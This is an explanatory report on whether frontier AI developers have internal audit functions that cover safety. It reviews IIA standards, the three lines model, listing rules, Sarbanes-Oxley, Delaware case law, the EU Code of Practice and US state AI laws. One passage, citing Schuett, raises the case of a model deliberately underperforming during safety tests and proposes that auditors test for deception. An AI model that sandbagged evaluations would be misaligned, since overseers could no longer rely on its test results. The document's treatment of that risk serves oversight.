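# Do frontier AI developers have internal audit that covers safety? The public evidence

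## What internal audit is, and what would show that it covers safety

An internal audit team, in-house or contracted, evaluates a company's governance, risk management and controls. It is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, trace the discipline to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. It is much less established at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous capabilities, and each has published a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models. Outsiders can read a good deal about that work, but it is harder for them to learn whether anyone independent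 of the executives checks it for the board.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international association with more than 245,000 members, sets the profession's rules. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define internal auditing as an "independent, objective assurance and advisory service" that helps an organisation evaluate and improve its governance, risk management and controls. Assurance means a reasoned statement, backed by evidence, that a process or control is adequate and works. The auditor needs a criterion, such as a regulation or the company's own policy, and a "finding" is a gap between that criterion and what the auditor sees. Internal audit functions have had to apply the current Standards since 9 January 2025, according to the web page for the IIA's *State of the Standards Survey*, though this is a professional rule, not a law.

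Internal auditors' independence depends on who can hire, fund and overrule them. The chief audit executive, who leads the function, must report directly to the board, usually through the audit committee, which oversees financial reporting. The board approves the function's charter, plan and budget, authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, and meets that person without other executives present. The chief audit executive can still report to management on day-to-day administration, preferably to the chief executive. The IIA gives the example of a chief audit executive who lacks independence because they report to the chief financial officer and audit the treasury, which that officer runs. An AI developer would have the same problem if its chief audit executive reported to the head of research and audited the research division's safety tests.

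The function can be small. One person can be enough under the IIA's definition, and a company can contract out the whole of it.

### The three lines model

In the IIA's three lines model, published in 2020 and updated in 2024, the first line runs the business and owns its risks, the second advises and challenges the first, and the third (internal audit) checks both on the board's behalf.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model, and its safety framework requires a test of whether the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Researchers run the test and report that the model stays below the company's danger threshold. They are in the first line because they are part of the effort to ship the product. A risk team, in the second line, then asks whether the researchers tried hard enough to draw the capability out, and whether they tested the version customers will get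 or an earlier one.

Internal audit examines both groups. The auditors read the test records and the risk team's objections, and interview people on each side. They assess whether the testers followed the procedure, whether the risk team's challenge was more than a formality, and whether the procedure could have caught a dangerous model. They report their findings to the board. They take no part in the release decision, because they would then have to audit their own decision.

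*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024), an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes four problems such auditors might find. A developer may never have tested for some capability. Laboratory results may poorly predict what a model does once customers have it. The people who run the evaluations often helped build the model and want it released, so they may play down a worrying result. Most evaluations record only behaviour, so they would be unreliable if a model learned to underperform on purpose during testing. Schuett proposes an audit step for each problem. Auditors would examine how the company chooses its evaluations, try to predict later results from early ones, sit in on the discussions of results, and, if they have the skill, test for deception directly.

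The board needs this help because its non-executive members work part-time and learn about risk from the executives they oversee, who may tell the board what it wants to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the company's risks are, and Schuett writes that the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report.

The lines are roles and need not match departments. The IIA allows the first and second to blend, so in a small company the same researchers might both run a test and question it. It is stricter about internal audit, requiring a qualified third party to provide assurance for any part of the company's risk management that the chief audit executive takes on.

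### Two senses of the term, and four things that are not internal audit

In corporate governance, "internal audit" means the function that reports to the board. Schuett distinguishes this from the looser use of the term elsewhere, which covers any audit that insiders carry out. Under the looser use, engineers who check a colleague's model against a list of ethical principles before launch have done an internal audit, whoever they report to. A company could therefore truthfully announce "internal audits" of its models without having an internal audit function.

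Internal audit in the narrow sense is defined by its mandate from the board and its reporting line back to the board, not by who employs the auditors. If a company contracts the function out, its internal auditors may all work for an accounting firm. Schuett notes that some researchers instead classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the company. On that reading, METR, a separate research organisation that has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, would count as an internal auditor. Several bodies that do useful safety work do not meet the narrow definition.

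A safety advisory group, such as the one OpenAI announced in 2023, reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. It is part of the second line because management uses its advice to make the decision. The IIA holds that such roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, so an advisory group with a direct channel to the board is still not internal audit.

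A red team attacks a model to find its failures. This produces knowledge about the model but may not examine how the company manages risk. Schuett's earlier paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), suggests that internal audit could engage a red team to see whether the first two lines had missed a risk. Red teaming is best thought of as a technique that either internal audit or the first two lines can use, so it matters who commissioned it and who was told the result.

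A compliance review, which checks whether the company followed its own policy, is closer to internal audit because internal auditors do this work too. If a safety framework requires new tests every six months, a company that tests on schedule passes. An internal auditor could also ask whether six months is short enough, given how fast the models change. A compliance review also doesn't have to be independent, since the company's legal staff can carry one out for the chief executive.

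External evaluators are more independent of management than any employee, but they depend on the access that the company grants. Gomez and colleagues report that METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models relied mainly on responses to detailed assumptions, with little direct inspection of the underlying sensitive evidence. Internal auditors, by contrast, should have unrestricted access to records and staff. Outside evaluations and security certificates also tend to be narrow, and Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence in 2025 that assurance at frontier developers extended to company-wide governance or to compliance with safety frameworks. Internal audit can rely on an evaluator's work, but the IIA requires the chief audit executive to document the grounds for doing so, and the internal audit function remains responsible for the conclusion.

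### Five questions, and the documents that would answer them

Whether internal audit covers safety at a given company breaks down into five questions, and the answer may be yes to only some of them. The IIA's Standards help answer them because each standard ends with examples of records that would demonstrate conformance. The IIA wrote those examples for quality assessors, who can ask to see internal papers.

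| Question | Document that would answer it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Does an internal audit function exist? | Internal audit charter; proxy statement, if the company is listed | A mandate from the board; a description of how the audit committee oversees the function |
| Is it independent? | Charter; board minutes | The chief audit executive's line to the board; yearly confirmation of independence |
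| Does its remit include AI safety? | Charter; audit plan | A scope wide enough for safety; a planned audit of, for example, dangerous-capability tests |
| Has it audited safety work? | Final audit report, or a published finding | What the auditors examined, against which criteria, and their conclusion |
| Did the board receive and act on the findings? | Board minutes; follow-up records | The date of the discussion, a person responsible, a deadline, and confirmation of the repair |

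A proxy statement is the document a listed company sends to shareholders before they vote at a meeting. It is the only item in the table that an outsider can expect to see, apart from findings a company chooses to publish. A private company normally has no reason to produce one.

An internal audit team can be fully independent and still spend all its time on payments and accounts, so proof that a developer has one is little evidence that it covers safety. The IIA lets a board restrict the scope of internal audit, for instance to financial statements, and Schuett observes that the field has traditionally had a strong financial focus. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* said in 2022 that most big technology companies had an internal audit team, but that those teams often neglected the societal risks of AI.

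Formal independence also has limits. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. A charter can show that internal audit has the right reporting line, but minutes showing that the chief audit executive brought a disagreement with management to the board would be better evidence that internal audit uses that line. The IIA requires the executive to do this when the disagreement affects internal audit's work.

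Internal audit can also cover safety to different degrees. Gomez and colleagues divide what it could examine into three levels. A model-level audit would examine whether dangerous-capability evaluations reflect what the model can really do, and whether the filters that block harmful outputs hold up under attack. A system-level audit would test the protection of model weights (the files that contain the trained model), the monitoring of use and the response to incidents. A governance-level audit would cover release decisions, escalation and the board's own oversight. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their results stay valid longest, but they can fail to reflect the technical reality. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. If an AI developer's auditors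 had reviewed only the terms of reference of its safety committee, the developer could truthfully say that internal audit covers safety, even though the auditors had checked very little of it.

The audit plan is probably the most informative document. The chief audit executive draws it up from a risk assessment at least once a year, and the board approves it. The IIA requires the chief audit executive to tell the board why the plan omits any high-risk area. If a developer's internal audit function follows the Standards and the company rates catastrophic misuse of its models as a high risk, the plan should include an audit of that risk, or there should be a recorded reason for leaving it out.

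A completed audit can also become outdated. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a major model is released roughly every 110 days, so three could come out between one annual audit and the next.

The last question covers both whether the board receives a report and whether management makes the agreed fixes. Auditors must confirm that the fixes have been made. If management has stalled, the chief audit executive must judge whether it has in effect accepted more risk than the company tolerates, and take the matter to the board if senior management does not resolve it.

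### How to read silence

Most of these documents are private, so a search usually finds no public statement from the company. How strongly that silence suggests the company lacks internal audit that covers safety depends on how likely it would be to disclose such an audit if it had one. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates for any real developer.

Start at 50% that a company's internal audit covers AI safety. Suppose that it would say so publicly with probability 30% if this were true and 2% if it were false (a company might, for example, call a compliance review an internal audit). Now imagine 100 such companies. Of the 50 whose audit covers safety, 15 speak and 35 stay silent. Of the 50 whose audit does not, one speaks and 49 stay silent. That leaves 84 silent companies, of which 35 have an audit that covers safety:

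35 / (35 + 49) ≈ 42%

A company's silence lowers the probability that it has such an audit from 50% to about 42%. Silence is weak evidence because most companies with such an audit would have kept quiet anyway.

The result changes when disclosure is expected. Suppose that a rule or strong custom made 90% of the companies with such an audit disclose it. Only five of those 50 would then stay silent, along with the same 49 companies without one, so the probability that a silent company has such an audit would fall to 5 / 54, or about 9%. A company's silence would lower the probability more in this case because fewer companies with an audit would stay silent.

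The 30% is the first figure to question. Schuett gives a reason to raise it: the first frontier developer to set up an internal audit function would probably get most of the publicity, and business partners and regulators would think better of it. But he also cautions that his observation that developers seemed to lack the function relied on public information, and that companies may keep such structures private or give them other names. For audit findings the figure should be far lower. The IIA requires the chief audit executive to seek advice from lawyers or senior management, as required, before releasing final results outside the organisation, and a report on weaknesses in the protection of model weights would help anyone trying to steal them. Suppose one company in 100 with a safety finding would publish it, and no company without one would claim to have it. Silence would then lower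 a 50% estimate that a company has such a finding to only 49.7%. An outsider can therefore infer almost nothing from the absence of published findings about whether the audits took place.

A public statement changes the estimate much more than silence does. In the first example, 16 companies make such a statement and 15 of them have the audit, which gives 94%. But that figure depends heavily on the assumption that only 2% of companies without the audit would make the statement. If the wording were loose enough for five of those 50 companies to use it, the probability would drop to 75%. Vague phrases such as "internal audits" or "independent review" call for the larger allowance for error.

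Silent documents from the same company are seldom independent evidence. The same lawyers and communications staff may clear its safety framework, blog posts and job advertisements, and one decision to keep quiet about internal audit would keep it out of all of them. Five silent sources, each with the original 30% and 2%, would lower the probability to about 16% if they were independent. If they share editors, the probability is somewhere between 16% and 42%, the figure for a single silent source, and the more their editing overlaps, the closer it is to 42%.

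## Which companies securities law and listing rules require to have internal audit

A company that is legally required to have an internal audit function probably has one, even if it never mentions it. No US federal statute requires companies in general to have one. The closest equivalent is a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) rule that applies only to companies listed there. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are listed on Nasdaq, which has no such rule, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed on any exchange.

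### The New York Stock Exchange rule

Section 303A.07(c) of the NYSE's Listed Company Manual requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. The exchange says the function's purpose is to give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management processes and internal controls (reproduced in Dunshee's 2026 blog post *IPOs*). A company can outsource the function, but not to the firm that audits its accounts.

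The phrase "risk management processes" covers more than finance, and at an AI developer it could easily include tests for dangerous capabilities. But the rule doesn't list the risks that internal audit must examine, so a company would still comply if its auditors spent the whole year on payments. The rule is also looser on independence than the IIA's Standards. The audit committee must oversee internal audit's performance, which Wachtell Lipton's *Audit Committee Guide* (2023) counts among the committee's main responsibilities, and must meet the internal auditors separately from management. The manual does not reserve the hiring, dismissal or budget of the chief audit executive for the board. An NYSE listing is therefore good evidence that an internal audit function exists, but much weaker evidence that it is independent or examines safety.

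Founder control does not exempt a company from the internal audit rule. NYSE (2026) excuses a company from some governance standards if one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, but the law firm Perkins Coie notes that such a company must still meet the audit committee requirements, which include the internal audit rule. The NYSE manual lets foreign companies follow their home country's practice on most of these governance standards.

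The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve changes to exchange rules, approved section 303A of the NYSE's rules in November 2003 (SEC 2004). At first, a company going public needed to have internal audit when it listed (SEC 2013). In August 2013 the SEC approved a one-year transition period, to match one that the NYSE already gave other companies, according to Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements* (2013). In the summer of 2026 the NYSE proposed extending the transition to five years while keeping the requirement itself.

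The NYSE argues that newly listed companies are busy upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff, and that new directors need time to learn the business before they can design a useful audit function. It adds that other protections, above all those of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, cover the gap. According to Dunshee, the exchange presents the Act as a later law that made the exchange's own rule a supplement. But Congress passed the Act in July 2002, more than a year before the SEC approved section 303A, though companies did not begin filing the Act's reports on internal control until late 2004.

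The NYSE also has a commercial motive. It points out that Nasdaq does not require internal audit, and a September 2026 opinion piece in Accounting Today argues that the NYSE's internal audit rule probably puts it at a disadvantage in attracting new listings.

Internal auditors objected strongly. The IIA first asked for more time to comment, in its *Request for Extension of the Comment Period* (2026), and then urged the SEC to reject the proposal (Cohn, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*, 2026). CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline* reports that the vast majority of more than 100 comment letters were worried or opposed. The number of letters is weak evidence of what investors think, because many of the writers work in the profession that the rule supports. The SEC's *Comments on NYSE Rulemaking*, for example, lists one from a "Junior Internal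 Audit Professional". Still, if companies' controls are unfinished, as the NYSE describes them, that is also a reason to have someone check those controls early.

Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026) says the SEC has 45 days to act on the proposal, or 90 if it extends that deadline. Counting from the proposal's publication in mid-August, the 90 days end in mid-November 2026, unless the SEC opens formal proceedings. At the release pace Gomez and colleagues estimate, an AI developer that listed on the NYSE could release about 16 major models before it needed internal audit under the proposed rule, compared with three under the present rule.

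### Nasdaq's withdrawn proposal

Nasdaq nearly adopted a similar rule. In February 2013 it filed proposed Rule 5645, published by the SEC, under which each company "must establish and maintain an internal audit function". Goodwin's *Nasdaq Proposes Rule Requiring Internal Audit Function at All Listed Companies* (2013) called it substantially similar to the NYSE rule. Companies would have had until 31 December 2013 to comply and could have contracted the work out. The function would have had to develop remedies for the weaknesses it found, which fit poorly with the three lines model because auditors might later have had to assess their own remedies.

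Nasdaq withdrew the proposal four months later, according to the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Change* (2013). It told its listed companies that it needed to consider the "breadth and nature" of the comments and intended to revise and resubmit the rule. Many of the comments concerned the burden on smaller companies, according to WilmerHale's *NASDAQ Withdraws Internal Audit Proposal*. Nasdaq still has no such rule, and the NYSE relied on that fact in its 2026 filing.

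The objections were mainly about small companies, but the withdrawal also left some of the world's largest companies with no listing rule that requires internal audit. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia all trade on Nasdaq and could reduce or restructure internal audit without breaching its rules, provided they still met their duties under Sarbanes-Oxley.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

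Congress passed the Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Three of its provisions are relevant here, but none explicitly requires internal audit.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. They must also state that they have told the audit committee and the outside auditor about serious control weaknesses and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in those controls.

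Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year and publish its conclusion. This control consists of the procedures that make the published accounts reliable. Management cannot call these procedures effective if it finds a "material weakness", a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts going unnoticed.

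Under section 404(b), the outside accounting firm examines the same controls and gives its own opinion, called an attestation.

A newly listed company signs section 302 certificates from its first periodic report, but the SEC does not require it to comply with section 404 until its second annual report. Section 404(c) exempts companies below the SEC's size thresholds from the attestation, and the Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act of 2012 exempts "emerging growth companies" from it for up to five years after they go public. A company with annual revenue of $1.235 billion or more does not qualify as an emerging growth company, so the largest AI developers cannot use that exemption.

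The SEC proposed in May 2026 to widen the exemption. Under current rules, a company becomes a "large accelerated filer", the category with the fullest duties, once its public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) reaches $700 million and it has reported to the SEC for 12 months. The proposal would raise these thresholds to $2 billion and 60 months, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. A company below either threshold would be exempt from the attestation. The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies, accounting for about 6.5% of the total public float, would be exempt.

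Those percentages suggest that the proposal spares small companies and leaves the giants alone. That is true of giants that listed long ago. The 60-month condition applies at any size, however, so an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would also go without an attestation for about five years after listing. Suppose a developer of that size lists in March 2027 and its financial year ends in December:

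| Duty | Under the current rules | If the SEC adopts both proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' certificates (section 302) | Spring 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| Management's assessment (section 404(a)) | Early 2029, for the year 2028 | Early 2029, for the year 2028 |
| Outside auditor's attestation (section 404(b)) | Early 2029, for the year 2028 | Early 2033, for the year 2032 |
| Internal audit function, if listed on the NYSE | March 2028 | March 2032 |
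| Internal audit function, if listed on Nasdaq | No duty | No duty |

The SEC's proposal would weaken one of the NYSE's reasons for giving companies longer to set up internal audit. The NYSE justifies the delay partly by pointing to the Act's assessments and attestations, but the SEC would remove the attestation for much the same years. If both proposals were adopted, the board would depend during those years on management's assessment of its own controls and on the annual audit of the accounts.

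Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. He supports simpler categories, but argues that Congress meant the lighter regime as a temporary on-ramp for new companies, and that the proposal would make it the permanent default for any company that stays below the new thresholds. Section 404(c) defines the exempt companies using the SEC's own categories, so the agency can widen the exemption by redefining a category, and Georgiev questions whether Congress gave it that much power. Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026) described the proposal as not yet final in early November 2026. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) expects final rules on some of the SEC's main public-company projects in early 2027, and warns that they may not outlast the present administration.

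### Why large companies build internal audit anyway, and why the duty stops at the accounts

Section 404(a) creates a great deal of work at a large company. For example, if a company charges customers by the amount of text its model processes, its accounts are right only if the usage meter is accurate, the price list is current, the invoices match the meter and no unauthorised person can alter any of these. Someone has to identify each control, check the records behind a sample of transactions and write down the result. Executives who sign certificates about the controls want evidence that this was done.

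Section 201 of the Act bars the accounting firm that audits a company's books from also providing its internal audit, so the company needs its own staff or a second firm to do it. Companies also have a financial incentive to have good internal auditors, who can reduce the work that the outside firm has to do. The standard for attestations, AS 2201 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (which regulates auditors), lets the outside auditor use tests by people inside the company if they are competent and objective.

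None of this requires the company to have the testers report to the board. A controls team that reports to the chief financial officer can gather the evidence for section 404(a), and many companies have such a team, which belongs to the second line. A clean report on internal control shows that somebody tested the controls over the accounts, but an outsider can't tell from the report alone whether internal audit in the narrow sense did any of the testing.

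The Act's requirements for controls also cover only financial reporting. If the researchers in the earlier example botch their test of whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and the company releases a dangerous model, its reported revenue and costs may still be correct. Management could truthfully report effective internal control over financial reporting that year. The duty would apply to the episode only through its effect on the accounts, for instance if the company failed to record a probable legal liability.

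A court considered this limit in the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian state hackers had used to enter government networks. The SEC argued that SolarWinds' poor cybersecurity was a failure of "internal accounting controls", a related requirement in an older statute. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York rejected the argument, holding that the phrase refers to financial accounting. On that reading, weak protection of even very valuable model weights would not breach that requirement.

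Section 302 goes somewhat further, because the executives must also vouch for "disclosure controls", the procedures that bring information to the people who decide what the company tells investors. In 2021 the SEC fined First American, a title insurance company, about $488,000 over these controls. Months before a journalist reported a flaw that exposed customers' documents, the company's security staff had found it but had not told the senior executives who approved its public statements. A listed AI developer could face the same kind of case if its research division never told senior executives about a serious safety failure. The fault would be in how information reached investors, so the SEC would not need to decide whether the safety test was any good.

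### What binds a private company

Listing rules bind a company through its agreement with an exchange, and sections 302 and 404 apply to companies that file periodic reports with the SEC. Neither applies to a private company, but a company can become subject to sections 302 and 404 without listing if it sells bonds to the public in a registered offering or has too many shareholders. The usual limit is 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise, once the company has more than $10 million in assets. Congress excluded employees who received their shares as pay under certain exempt plans, so a developer can pay thousands of people partly in shares and stay private.

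The directors of a private company still have duties under the law of the state where it is incorporated, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is Delaware. In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to make sure that the company has a system for bringing important information to the board. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that directors are liable if they utterly fail to put any such system in place, or if they have one and consciously ignore it.

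*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how this applies to safety at a private company, Blue Bell Creameries, which made little besides ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people, and the company had to stop production and recall everything it had sold. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it, while managers had been receiving worrying test results for years. The directors replied that Blue Bell followed food regulations, gave its staff safety manuals and commissioned occasional audits. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because none of this amounted to a system for the board itself to oversee a "mission critical" risk.

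Blue Bell's occasional audits did not help its directors because nothing in the complaint suggested that the board had used them to oversee food safety. But the court didn't tell Blue Bell to set up an audit team, and a board committee that received scheduled reports from the managers in charge of food safety might well have been enough. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's directors could probably meet the duty through a safety committee that hears from the company's own researchers, even if nobody independent checks their reports.

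*Caremark* also puts little pressure on directors in practice, because shareholders have to show bad faith, usually after the harm has happened, and most suits fail early. Delaware's judges are more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring legal requirements than for misjudging a business risk. In a 2009 case over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery refused to treat the directors' failure to foresee those losses as a breach of duty. A developer's lawyers could argue that a new model's severe risks are also business risks, at least where no statute covers them. New legal duties on AI safety would weaken that argument.

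A company can meet the NYSE's internal audit requirement without its board receiving independent assurance about safety. Boeing is listed on the NYSE and is subject to that requirement, section 303A.07(c). After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, and in 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed the central claim to proceed. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aeroplane safety and that the audit committee's work on risk had concentrated on finance. The case settled before trial, so no court tested these allegations against the evidence.

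Lenders and investors can demand more by contract. A bank that finances data centres will usually want annual audited accounts and a certificate that the borrower has met the loan's financial conditions. A large shareholder may negotiate access to information or a board seat. Either could also require internal audit that covers safety. However, these agreements are normally confidential and a lender's main concern is repayment, so an outsider cannot assume that a particular contract includes such a clause.

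### Hong Kong's rule of comply or explain

Under the Corporate Governance Code of Hong Kong's stock exchange, a listed company should have an internal audit function. A company without one should review every year whether it needs one and explain in its published corporate governance report why it has none. The provision took effect for financial years beginning in 2016. It covers Tencent and two younger Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

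The Code is less strict than the NYSE rule, because a company can comply by explaining why it has no internal audit, but it is more useful to outsiders. Section 303A.07(c) requires an NYSE company to have the function but not to publish an account of what it does, and a Nasdaq company need not mention internal audit at all. If a Hong Kong company gives no reasons for lacking internal audit, an outsider can infer that it either has the function or has departed from the Code. The Code also describes internal audit as an independent appraisal of risk management as well as internal control, and the board's annual review should cover operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. A company need not disclose whether its internal auditors have examined the safety of an AI model, or which risks are in the audit plan.

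## What AI laws and codes ask for by way of internal assurance

Stock exchange rules on internal audit do not mention AI. The newer laws and codes on AI cover the severe risks of AI models in detail, but the main ones in the EU and the United States do not require developers to have an internal audit function. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because it names internal audit as one way to give a board assurance about safety.

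### How the EU Code divides responsibility

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a model. It does not mention internal audit. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter. They state in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they wrote it for only about 5 to 15 companies.

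In Commitment 8 of that chapter, signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities that closely match the three lines model, although the Code does not use that name.

| Responsibility | The task | Who might hold it, in the Code's examples | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A risk committee or audit committee | The board |
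| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Head of research, head of product | First line |
| Support and monitoring | Help and check the owners, and conduct risk assessments | Chief risk officer | Second line |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether all of this is adequate | Chief audit executive, head of internal audit, a sub-committee | Third line |

The Code's basic duty is looser than it appears in the table. A signatory must make someone responsible for giving the board "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance". But companies need to involve internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit function, only "if available". A company without such a function can give the job to someone else instead of creating one.

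The Code also describes a fuller arrangement, and a company that adopts it is presumed to have met the measure. Under this arrangement, the company must make a particular party responsible for assurance, and "an internal audit function, or equivalent" must support that party. A head of internal audit is only an example of who might hold the job. A company can also reject the arrangement and try to show that it meets the measure in some other way.

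The chapter's glossary does not define "internal audit function" or "equivalent". A contracted team already counts as internal audit, so "or equivalent" must cover teams that do the same work under another name or without every feature the IIA requires. For example, a team of five that chooses which safety tests to examine, can see all the records and reports to a board committee seems a fair equivalent, even if it has never been called internal audit. A compliance group inside the research division that reads its colleagues' reports before a release is a much weaker candidate, because its head answers to the person who wants the release.

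Two passages support the stricter reading. Signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the Code's aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and assurance must go to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. However, the Code is more explicit about separation in the second line. It bars the executive responsible for support and monitoring from also running research or product development, but it has no matching rule for the party that provides assurance, and its glossary defines independence only for outsiders. A company could therefore give the assurance job to someone with a stake in the release, though this would be hard to reconcile with the Code's purpose.

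Signatories must also assess their own frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The assessment covers whether the company followed the framework and whether the framework is adequate for the risks. This is very close to what an internal auditor would examine, and it goes beyond a compliance review. However, the Code does not require the assessor to be independent, so the researchers who wrote the framework could also assess it.

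Smaller companies have an easier route: the board itself can periodically review risk management, for example by approving the framework assessment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have far too many employees to qualify.

### Who signed the Code, and what outsiders can see of it

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation, according to Euronews (2025). No Chinese developer was among the first signatories, as TechInformed noted, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax are still not on the Commission's list.

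Meta must comply with the AI Act even though it refused to sign the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that a company that has not signed must show that it complies by other means. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission also accepted that signatories might need time to carry out all their commitments, so a signature from August 2025 does not show that a company had assigned the assurance job by then.

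The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these powers enforce the Act rather than the Code, the Commission could not fine a developer merely for lacking internal audit. It would have to show that the company had breached a duty in the Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The power to demand information may matter more for internal audit, because signatories agree to keep track of their processes and key decisions on systemic risk and to supply this information on request. The Commission's AI Office could therefore ask who provides assurance to the board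 and what that person has examined.

A signatory's framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The AI Office receives the unredacted text within five business days of the company's final approval, but the public sees much less. The company publishes only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A developer could therefore describe a well-staffed internal audit team to the AI Office without mentioning it in public.

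### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

US state laws focus on publication and, in Illinois, outside audit. The table shows two California bills from the 2025–26 session, SB 813 and AB 1405, as they stood in 2025.

| Measure | Description of governance | Outside audit | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Required | Not required | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Required | Not required | Not required |
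| Illinois, SB 315 | Required | Required every year from 2028 | Not required, but the outside auditor assesses internal controls |
| California, SB 813 (2025 text) | Not its subject | Voluntary certification by private bodies | Not required |
| California, AB 1405 (2025 text) | Not its subject | Rules for AI auditors, but no general duty to hire one | Not required |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that the company uses to make sure it follows the framework's procedures. A company could satisfy this requirement by describing a release committee made up entirely of executives.

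SB 53 seems to omit an audit requirement deliberately. An earlier bill by the same senator, SB 1047, would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups SB 53 with laws under which developers assess and disclose their own risk management, with no requirement for independent verification.

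SB 53 still makes what a company writes about internal audit more credible. A large developer must follow its own published framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company promises in its framework that internal audit will examine its dangerous-capability tests, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it breaks that promise, which makes the promise stronger evidence than the same sentence in a blog post.

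SB 53 also requires the company to give employees who assess or manage these risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and to pass the reports to its officers and directors at least every quarter. This gives directors safety information that managers have not selected for them. But it depends on an employee noticing a problem and choosing to report it, whereas an internal auditor examines the tests whether or not anyone has complained.

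New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the amended act follows the same template as SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to describe their governance but does not require any audit.

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The state's House voted 110 to 0 for the bill, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three states' laws have almost identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. It also reports that OpenAI endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a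 de facto national standard.

The audit duty applies to frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law, and as much as $3 million after that. For a company just above the threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share.

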